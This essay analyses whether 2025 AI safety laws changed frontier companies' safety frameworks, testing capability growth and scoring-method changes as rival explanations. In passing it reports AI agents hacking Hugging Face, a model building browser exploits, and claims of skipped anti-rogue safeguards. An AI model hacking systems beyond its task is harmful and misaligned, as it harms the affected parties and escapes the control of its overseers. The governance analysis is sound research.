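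Stelling and colleagues think low scores may be natural in so young a field, but they also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance. Most of the companies, for example, scored zero on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk.

The frameworks had plenty of room to improve, but SB 53 requires little of that improvement. A company has to describe its approach to ten topics and then follow its own description. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that SB 53 doesn't oblige a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. A company that scored 18 per cent could probably comply after modest additions. If its score then rose to 40 per cent, California's legal minimum would explain only a small part of the rise.

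Some promises had meanwhile become weaker. Two companies revised their frameworks during Stelling and colleagues' study, which let the researchers compare versions. In February 2025 xAI had committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. In August it wrote only that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it "may" do so.

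The other company, Google DeepMind, added risks and extended its reviews in the third version of its framework, released in September 2025. But it also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function" and removed a numerical example from its threshold for models that speed up AI research. The new version let the company justify releasing a model on the grounds that it added little to the risk from what competitors had released. The framework therefore covered more topics than before but may have contained fewer firm commitments, so whether it grew stronger depends on which is counted.

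OpenAI had loosened its safety framework by 15 April 2025, and SB 53 didn't acquire its transparency duties until July, so fear of California's fines can't explain the change. This suggests that the possibility raised in the first section, that companies promise less once a promise is legally binding, isn't the main reason frameworks weakened. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, but now said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Given the condition about rivals, competition seems a much better explanation for OpenAI's change.

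OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), emphasises stronger requirements for reducing severe risks and doesn't present the revision as a loosening. Both accounts can be accurate, since a company can tighten its rules for some risks while giving itself more freedom elsewhere.

Legal caution could still have contributed to the changes at xAI and DeepMind, which came after July. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for those changes, although Google and xAI had both promised in Seoul to give public reasons. Without reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing away from its commitments.

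### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic made the best-known change on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. In version 3.0 of its policy, it dropped the commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic wrote that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

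The change was smaller in practice than in the headlines. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, point out that an escape clause had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they note that it kept all its existing safeguards. Anthropic gave up a promise about a future emergency, so a study of its conduct in the spring of 2026 might find no difference.

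SB 53 permitted the change, since a large developer may revise its framework as it likes if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The revision doesn't prove that the law had no effect, because Anthropic might have withdrawn more without it. Fear of liability is an unlikely motive, because by February Anthropic had named a different document as its framework under SB 53. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and still withdrew its most prominent promise soon after the law took effect, which is evidence against the view that the 2025 rules locked in companies' earlier promises.

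The laws may also have had a positive effect on the same revision. In it, Anthropic committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund observe that the contents look broadly like what companies must already send to authorities under SB 53 and the Code. Once a company has to write such a report for officials, a public version takes less work to produce. Anthropic did not give this as a reason, and it had published a similar report in May 2025, so this explanation remains a guess. But a researcher who recorded only the lost pause commitment would miss this possible effect.

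One company's revision can also affect the others. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic now also promises to make a significant effort to match more effective safeguards at other companies if the cost is comparable. If DeepMind weakened its framework in 2027, the cause could be a decision Anthropic made in 2026, even if no law had changed.

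### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described it as the first such plan from a major AI company. The new framework covered SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remained a voluntary statement of what Anthropic thinks best practice should be, including where that goes beyond the law or differs from it.

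OpenAI (2026) did much the same on 28 May 2026, when it published a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said the new framework was meant to explain how its practices align with new legal requirements. The 20-page document is the company's official framework under SB 53 and, for the EU, the public summary of the longer framework that the Code requires.

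Gallagher argues that Anthropic kept the documents separate because it treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments". In her view, it left its detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which nobody can enforce, and put vaguer ones in the compliance framework, which binds it. She considers the framework much thinner than the policy and says it ties no binding safeguards to its levels of risk.

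Both explanations predict that a company will have two documents, so the contents of those documents are more informative than their existence. If OpenAI mainly wanted to explain its practices to regulators, the two frameworks should be about equally firm where they cover the same topics. If it wanted to limit its liability, the legal one should be less firm.

The comparison gives a mixed result. For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI's legal framework uses almost the same thresholds as the Preparedness Framework, in places word for word. OpenAI also states there that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The legal framework even covers more risks, since it includes harmful manipulation, which is not among the Preparedness Framework's main categories. (OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no levels for it.)

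The legal framework is less specific, however, about what OpenAI will do when a model crosses a threshold. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to robust safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" level, and to safeguards even during development for one that reaches "Critical". The tables in the legal framework describe what a model can do at each level, with examples, but don't tie any level to particular safeguards. OpenAI instead promises measures tailored to the model "as appropriate".

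OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity, and in February 2026 the Midas Project accused the company of skipping the safeguards against a model going rogue that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed this one could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Under the newer legal framework, a critic would struggle even to make such an accusation, because the cybersecurity level does not trigger any specific safeguard.

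OpenAI may have drawn that lesson from the dispute, or it may have planned a separate document all along. The date fits several explanations, because the end of May was three and a half months after the accusation, nearly five months after SB 53 took effect, and nine weeks before the EU could start imposing fines.

How much to trust companies' stated reasons depends on what they have to gain. Anthropic claims that its policy led OpenAI and DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months" and helped to shape the laws in California, New York and the EU. SB 53's findings support the claim about the laws, as do Williams and Freund. The claim about competitors is less well supported. DeepMind's framework came eight months after Anthropic's, just before the Seoul summit, and OpenAI credits METR, not Anthropic, with first proposing such policies.

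Company statements are more credible when they admit a problem. Anthropic gained little by conceding that its thresholds had been "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, as saying that the old policy created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Because he had reason to keep quiet about this pressure, his account is useful evidence that a strict promise can distort the tests it depends on.

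OpenAI's statement that it wrote its new framework to meet legal requirements is also fairly strong evidence, because the document would have little purpose without the laws. It may be the clearest case of a framework written because of the new rules. But OpenAI names SB 53 and the Code together, so the statement is evidence of their joint effect. Either one alone would still have led OpenAI to write a framework, since it owed one to the EU and had to publish one for California.

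Having two documents also makes Anthropic's commitments harder to track over time. Until December 2025, they were in a single document. A researcher who follows only the Responsible Scaling Policy will see the commitments weaken in February 2026, while one who follows only compliance documents will see a binding framework appear in December 2025 with no earlier version. It would be better to score both documents together and mark which promises an authority could enforce, although those scores would be hard to compare with scores from before the split.

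## Rising model capability as a rival explanation

The leading frameworks tie stronger safeguards to more capable models, so a company that follows an unchanged framework will still take more precautions as its models improve. Models were improving quickly when the 2025 rules arrived, so some of the caution that followed would have come without the rules.

### How stronger models change safety practice

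Rising capability can change a company's safety practices without any action by legislators, most predictably when a model crosses a threshold that the company set in advance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, from February 2025, provides for "early warning evaluations", which are tests with an alert threshold. A result above the threshold means the model may have reached a level of ability that DeepMind considers dangerous without extra safeguards.

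Testers can also find dangers that no threshold covers. In 2025 SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI model that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model's skill at retrieving and analysing many sources gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user. Outsiders can make such discoveries without the developer's help. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. That result gives developers a reason to tighten their own safeguards against hacking, whatever the law requires.

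Public incidents have a similar effect and also embarrass the developer. OpenAI had strong reason to secure its test environments as soon as its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, four months before California sued.

Customers and governments may also ask for more precautions as models improve. A bank that gives an agent access to its systems will want assurances it never needed from a chatbot that drafted emails. But some customers want fewer safeguards, such as a biomedical researcher whose questions keep setting off a model's filters. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

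Journalists apply pressure too. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April 2025 that Google had apparently broken its promises to governments by not publishing a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card summarises a model's limitations, safeguards and safety tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out a week later, before any of the three rules applied. The article may have sped up publication, but it may also have changed nothing, because Google had already told Fortune on 2 April that a card was coming.

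### Three decisions between May and August 2025

Anthropic first used its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. All its earlier models had run under ASL-2, which meant training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it from opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 added automatic filters that screen questions and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, it also added more than 100 security controls, including early limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store the model. Such changes in a company's practice are harder to find than new promises.

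Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required them unless the company could show that a model was well short of the capability threshold, and allowed the company to err on the side of caution. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 hadn't crossed the threshold. If it had removed them, a researcher counting safeguards would have recorded a decline, even though the company was following its policy as carefully as before.

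On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the first of its products to receive that rating for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI defines High as the ability to give meaningful help to a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. In tests, the model did no better than its predecessors on a set of virology questions and was about as good at hacking as o3, OpenAI's reasoning model from April. But it correctly answered four of ten difficult questions that required searching the scientific literature, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been close to the High threshold and that several small improvements could together move a model past it.

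Google gave a comparable warning on 1 August, with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google judged that the model knew enough about some kinds of weapons of mass destruction to reach the company's early alert threshold. Google needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the dangerous level. In the meantime, it added safeguards, such as monitoring for serious misuse and closing abusive accounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached a similar alert threshold for cyberattacks.

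The next table shows where each rule stood on the day of each decision.

| Decision | Code of Practice | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May 2025 | Third draft; final text seven weeks away | Bill without transparency duties | Bill not yet passed |
| OpenAI, 17 July 2025 | Published a week before; AI Act duties 16 days away | Transparency duties added eight days before; not yet passed | Passed but unsigned |
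| Google, 1 August 2025 | Published; AI Act duties due the next day | Not yet passed | Passed but unsigned |

None of the rules was in force when the three companies made their decisions. Anthropic's decision is the best evidence that capability alone can change a company's conduct, because Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for stronger models since 2023 and was preparing them before the final Code existed. The evidence from OpenAI and Google is weaker because both could already read the final Code, and they might well have wanted safeguards in place before they had to explain their risk management to the EU.

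Google's date is especially hard to interpret because the company published its model card on the last day before the AI Act's cut-off for older models, which get two extra years to comply. The date alone doesn't show whether Google hurried to meet the cut-off or launched when its product was ready.

All three companies acted before they were sure that a model had crossed the threshold. A company that wants to keep its word has little choice once a crossing is certain, but an uncertain crossing calls for judgement, and the people deciding may be thinking about journalists, lawsuits and upcoming laws. Stronger models probably explain why three companies faced the same question within ten weeks, but the rules then being written may have had some influence on their answers.

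OpenAI released GPT-5 six days after Google's warning and five days after the AI Act's duties began to apply. It treated the version that reasons at length as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI had already adopted the High safeguards in July, before the duties applied, when it released ChatGPT Agent. A researcher who compared GPT-5 only with o3, an earlier model with weaker safeguards, would miss this and see the improvement as a clear success for the Act.

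### How fast models improved

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table below uses these scores to show the record at roughly six-month intervals.

| Date | Model with the record | Score | Gain since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | |
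| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 12.7 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 4.8 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 7.6 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The largest gain came in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI finds that the record has since risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. The record rose faster from June to December 2025, when most of the rules arrived, than in the half-year before, and about as fast as in the half-year after. The difference from the half-year before may be noise, since the margin of error on a single score is two or three points and sometimes more.

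Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the same question on four measures. Progress on three of them sped up when reasoning models arrived, and those models improved two to three times as fast as others. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with tight limits on attempts.

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that the best time horizon had doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025, up to August. At those rates, the horizon would grow nearly fourfold in a year and about six and a half times in a year, respectively. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) put the long-run doubling time at 196 days. By this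 measure, too, progress had sped up before most of the rules could apply.

Progress in the winter of 2025–26 is harder to judge. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. But METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newer model, and the margin of error on its estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Progress could therefore have nearly stopped or been extraordinarily fast.

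The pace of capability growth is easier to measure than the level of capability. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but one plausible kind of error could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Unfortunately, whether a model needs stronger safeguards depends on the level.

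Anthropic's models may have started improving faster just as the rules arrived. METR estimated that the company's scores on a measure called AECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought that AI had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence. Governor Newsom had signed California's SB 53 at the end of September. The law is not a plausible cause of the faster progress, but if Anthropic changed its safety practice that winter, both the law and the faster progress are possible reasons.

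The public record shows no clear change of pace between July 2025 and January 2026. The clearest acceleration came about a year before. Epoch AI dated the acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024, which matters for anyone studying the Code's early influence because the Code's first draft appeared a month later. There may have been another acceleration in late 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that November, about six points above the earlier trend. By then, the EU had been able to impose fines for only three months.

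Even steady progress can cause a sudden change in safety practice, because companies add safeguards when a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a company will introduce strict safeguards once its best model reaches 150 on some index. The model now scores 143 and gains 14 points a year. The company changes nothing for six months, then introduces all the safeguards at once. If a law takes effect in the same month, it will seem to have caused the change. Subtracting a steady trend from the data wouldn't correct this mistake, because the safeguards didn't arrive steadily.

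### Which way the bias runs

If nothing else changed, and if the two effects simply add up, a before-and-after comparison measures:

measured change = effect of the rules + effect of stronger models

Models became more capable throughout the period, so the second term is rarely zero. Depending on the outcome being measured, it can make the rules look more effective than they were or hide their benefits.

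Rising model capability makes the rules look more effective than they are if the outcome is the number of safeguards. Suppose a company releases ten models a year and gives strict safeguards to any that its tests rate as dangerous. Two models qualify in 2025. In 2026 its models are more capable, and seven would qualify even without a law. A law that takes effect on 1 January 2026 leads the company to protect one more, for a total of eight. Comparing the two years would attribute all six additional protected models to the law, although it caused only one of them.

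Before July 2025, OpenAI had not treated any product as High for biological risk. By August 2026, it was treating both models in its latest ChatGPT update as High for biology and cybersecurity. SB 53 took effect between those dates, but OpenAI's own framework called for stronger safeguards as its models reached each level.

When the outcome measured is harm, rising model capability can hide a law's benefit. Suppose that AI agents cause 40 serious incidents in 2025. In 2026 they are more capable and more widely used, and without the law they would have caused 100. The law prevents 40 of these, leaving 60. Despite that reduction, a newspaper could correctly report that incidents had risen by half since the law took effect.

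Rising capability could also affect transparency, though less obviously. Google declined to publish details of the threats it had considered for Deep Think, because someone might misuse them. This reason becomes stronger as models can provide more information about weapons. A transparency law could therefore lead a company to publish more about its procedures while stronger models lead it to publish less about its findings. If the two effects cancelled out, the law would appear to have had no effect.

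Knowing the direction of the bias still helps, because it limits the possible answers. In the first example, stronger models can only have added safeguards, so the law accounts for at most six of the new ones. If incidents had fallen from 40 to 35 while models improved, whatever reduced them would have prevented at least five, provided that stronger models did not themselves reduce incidents on balance. This second limit is less secure because stronger models may cause more harm when they go wrong, but they may also make fewer mistakes, and they trigger safeguards that prevent some incidents.

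### Why a capability score does not settle the matter

Comparing models of equal ability is the obvious remedy, but it may not rule out capability as an explanation. If two models both score 150 and the one released after the law has more safeguards, the difference could still come from capability.

But a general capability score is a poor guide to which models companies consider dangerous. Claude Opus 4, released with ASL-3 safeguards, scores 143 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o3, released five weeks earlier, scores 147, but OpenAI did not treat it as High. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released under the weaker ASL-2 standard, scores 142, and its difference from Opus 4 is within the margin of error. The index has no score for ChatGPT Agent or Deep Think. Anyone adjusting for the index would conclude that capability had little to do with the companies' decisions in 2025, although all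 three companies gave it as their reason.

The best public measures of capability cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but the 2025 decisions were mainly about biology. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Programming is not getting easier to measure either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to assess as they grow.

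Companies also keep some of the most relevant evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This reason is understandable, but the redactions mean that outsiders can adjust only for the capability that companies are willing to reveal.

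Timing is another difficulty, because companies respond to models that the public hasn't seen, and sometimes to models that don't exist yet. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic began putting the stricter standard in place when its latest model was still Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not require it, to prepare for the models it expected next. Public scores date from a model's release, so in the data these preparations would come before the capability that prompted them, and an analyst could easily attribute them to a law passed in the meantime.

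Capability also influences legislators, as SB 53's findings show, and they don't rely on an index either. They hear about worrying test results and experts' warnings, which reflect dangers that a general score may miss. If those same dangers led companies to add safeguards, the law and the safeguards would tend to arrive together even among models with identical scores. Adjusting for the score would remove only part of this spurious correlation.

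Finally, a rule can change which models reach the public. Suppose a company has a model that scores 160 and would have released it in March. Because of a new law, it holds that model back for further testing and releases one that scores 152 instead. A researcher then compares the released model with another that scored 152 before the law, finds the same safeguards on both, and concludes that the law had no effect. But the law kept a more dangerous model off the market for months. The comparison missed this because the law had affected the score of the model that was released. The AI Act's cut-off for older models could have had the opposite effect by prompting a company to release a strong model early.

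Adjusting for model capability raises the same problem as adjusting for a company's later framework, but the problem is harder to avoid. A researcher can use the version of a framework from before the law, but a capability score from before the law soon becomes useless. A score from June 2025 describes models that the leading companies had replaced by 2026. Newer scores are relevant but may already reflect the law. Capability influences the next law, which influences the next release, which in turn influences later safeguards and laws.

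Medical researchers face a similar problem when doctors adjust a drug's dose as a patient's illness changes, while the drug itself affects the illness. They use statistical methods that reconstruct each decision from what the doctor knew at the time. These methods depend on good records of whatever influenced both the decisions and the patient's health. For frontier AI, those records would have to include the internal test results that companies saw before deciding what to release and how to protect it.

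## The scores used to measure company safety practice

Anyone who wants to draw a graph of how AI companies' safety practice has changed must decide what goes on the vertical axis. A simple count, such as the number of risks a framework covers, can rise without any gain in quality. A score can take quality into account, but it is useful here only if outsiders have scored the same companies several times. Two well-known measures meet that condition: the AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, and Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index. (SaferAI's scores are more detailed but cover only the frameworks.)

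### How graders arrive at a score

For the latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, safety tests and a company survey. They sorted it under 37 indicators, such as whether outside experts test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

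Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains that matched their expertise. An A+ is worth 4.3 points, a C+ 2.3 and an F nothing. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, and then:

overall score = sum of the six domain scores ÷ 6

Each expert reads the evidence for a domain, decides how much each indicator should count, and gives the domain a single grade instead of grading the 37 indicators one by one. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

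Stanford's index works more like a checklist of 100 indicators, and a company's score out of 100 depends on how many it discloses enough about. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition, scored thirteen companies, and their average was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. The average was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024.

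The Stanford index measures openness, so a company could score well by fully describing poor safety practices. About a third of its indicators cover the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The Safety Index comes closer to measuring what the 2025 rules were meant to change.

### Four rounds of grades

The table gives the Safety Index grades, with scores in brackets. The last column compares the July 2026 edition with the December 2025 one, which the institute calls its winter edition.

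| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change in grade (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Same (−0.01) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Down (−0.03) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Same (−0.07) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Up (+0.22) |
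| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | Down (−0.24) |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | Same (−0.11) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | Down (−0.52) |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | Down (−0.55) |
| Mistral | | | | F (0.33) | New |

The average score of the six companies that appear in all four editions rose from 1.25 to 1.57 and then to 1.74, then fell to 1.63. The largest rise came between the first two editions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the panel for the second edition finished grading on 9 July 2025, one day before the EU published the final Code. Part of the rise probably came from the frameworks written for the Paris deadline. Meta and xAI, which had no frameworks when the first panel graded them, went from an F for safety frameworks to a D+.

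The letter grades can be misleading. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, to just below the 2.3 points required for a C+. (The July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text.) Anthropic's overall score hardly changed, but its grades fell in risk assessment and information sharing and rose in the other four domains.

An average across companies also depends on which ones are included. The eight companies graded in December 2025 averaged 1.56 then and 1.39 the following July. The July edition added a ninth company, Mistral, which lowered that edition's average to 1.27 and accounts for 0.12 of the 0.28 fall between the two editions.

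### Scores that change when companies don't

A change in measurement can be a confounder, just like a second law or a stronger model. If graders became stricter in the same months that a rule arrived, the rule would look less effective than it was. Several features of the Safety Index changed with every edition:

| Edition | Indicators | Graders | Companies that answered the survey | Evidence up to |
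|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 7 | 2 of 6 | 27 November 2024 |
| July 2025 | 33 | 6 | 3 of 7 | 24 June 2025 |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 November 2025 |
| July 2026 | 37 | 7 | 5 of 9 | 3 June 2026 |

The number of indicators for July 2025 is not entirely certain. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives a total of 34, but the counts listed for the six domains add up to 33.

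Moving an indicator to another domain can affect scores as much as adding one. In July 2025, lobbying on safety laws was one of five indicators under governance. By December, the institute had renamed it and moved it to information sharing, where it was one of ten. If experts gave every indicator in a domain equal weight, lobbying's share of the overall score fell from a thirtieth to a sixtieth. Anthropic, which the institute considered relatively supportive of regulation, fell from A− to B− in governance. OpenAI rose from C− to C+ and Google DeepMind from D to C−; the institute urged both to lobby less against state laws. The three companies may also have changed how they govern themselves, but moving the lobbying indicator would have shifted their governance grades in the same directions.

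Two indicators were added to the current-harms domain in July 2026, one for major safety incidents and one for military use of AI. In the previous December, the domain had covered only model tests and a few protections, such as watermarks. Meta's grade in the domain then fell from D+ to D−, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Without an indicator for incidents, that case might have counted for much less.

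The graders also changed. Eleven people have served on the panels, but only four graded every edition: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sneha Revanur and Tegan Maharaj. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two members left and one joined. If four experts graded each domain, and a newcomer who was one full letter stricter replaced one of them in every domain, every company's score would fall by 0.25. That is far more than the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind changed in that period. Outsiders can't correct for a strict newcomer because individual grades are confidential.

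DeepSeek's scores suggest that the grading can be unstable. They nearly tripled between July and December 2025 and then more than halved, although the company had no published safety framework at any point. By December the institute had given its graders an explanation of Chinese regulation and added two panel members, one a specialist in Chinese AI governance. Those changes might explain the rise but not the fall, since they were still in place in July 2026.

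A company's score also depends on whether it answers the survey. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lowered a company's grade in the transparency domain by one step if it refused to engage, which reduced its overall score by about 0.05 points. Answering can have a larger effect by giving graders evidence they would otherwise lack, because the institute gives a zero where it has no information. Google, for example, has no public whistleblowing policy, but in July 2026 the institute rated the quality of its policy at 5.6 out of 10 based on Google's survey answers.

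The two American companies whose scores changed most between December 2025 and July 2026 had also changed whether they answered the survey. Meta answered for the first time and its score rose, while xAI, which had always answered before, stopped and its score fell, with the largest drops in governance and information sharing. At least some of the change was real, since reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed framework. But the scores alone can't show how much of either company's change came from answering or not answering the survey.

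A company can draw criticism by answering. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI assess such risks before internal use. A company that tested just as late but didn't disclose it would have avoided this criticism.

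Stanford's index has had similar problems. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Wan and colleagues attribute much of that year's 21-point rise to the change in method. The disclosures were real, but the researchers' request prompted them, so the index itself is another possible cause of changes in company behaviour.

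The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), made several of them harder to satisfy. Six of the thirteen companies didn't submit reports, so the researchers gathered information on those six themselves. Mistral was one of the six, and its score fell from 55 to 18. Meta did submit a report, but its score still fell from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* presents these figures as a decline in transparency, though it notes that the criteria had changed. Comparing individual disclosures is safer than comparing scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't, which is a decline whichever year's criteria are used.

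### When signing the Code raises the score

By December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had added an indicator for whether a company had signed the Code of Practice. The July edition had no indicator for the Code, which was not yet final. The institute thus changed its measure between the two editions a researcher would compare to find the Code's early effect.

Signing can raise a company's score even if the company changes nothing else. In a cause-and-effect diagram, an arrow would run directly from the rule to the score, bypassing practice. When the institute listed steps by which companies could improve their scores "with relatively modest effort", it advised Meta to sign and asked Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to consider signing.

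The direct effect is probably small. Signing is one of ten indicators in one of six domains, so if experts weighted them equally and treated a signature as an A and a refusal as an F, signing would add:

4.0 × 1/10 × 1/6 ≈ 0.07 points

But changes at the leading companies are small too. Without those 0.07 points, OpenAI would have scored 2.24 in December 2025 and received a C instead of a C+.

The graders may also have given signatures some weight elsewhere. According to the July 2026 report, the four companies without a published framework gained in the frameworks domain only for "signing" relevant commitments, though it also credits Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud with having dedicated safety teams. Mistral and Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, and Mistral had also signed the Code. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had signed neither, so it isn't clear which commitments the graders had in mind for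 them.

The new laws gave companies other ways to gain or lose points, by supporting or opposing them as bills. The Future of Life Institute's grading sheet on companies' attitudes to regulation records that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and that an industry group representing Google opposed it. An endorsement doesn't make a model safer, though it may be good evidence of a company's attitude.

The rules also influence what graders expect. For the December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute printed the Code's measures on the grading sheet beside summaries of the companies' frameworks. An expert could read that the Code calls for a body to oversee risk management and that xAI's framework doesn't identify one. In July 2026 the institute added provisions from SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. It told graders to treat all of this as context, not as a marking scheme. But graders who have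 just read a list of legal duties may still judge an unchanged framework more harshly, or judge one that uses the law's vocabulary more generously.

These links don't dominate the results. Mistral signed the Code and came last, while Meta refused to sign and had the largest gain. xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, fell sharply. But nobody outside the panel can remove the effect of signing from the scores, because the Safety Index experts give one grade for the whole domain instead of scoring separate items that a researcher could leave out of the total.

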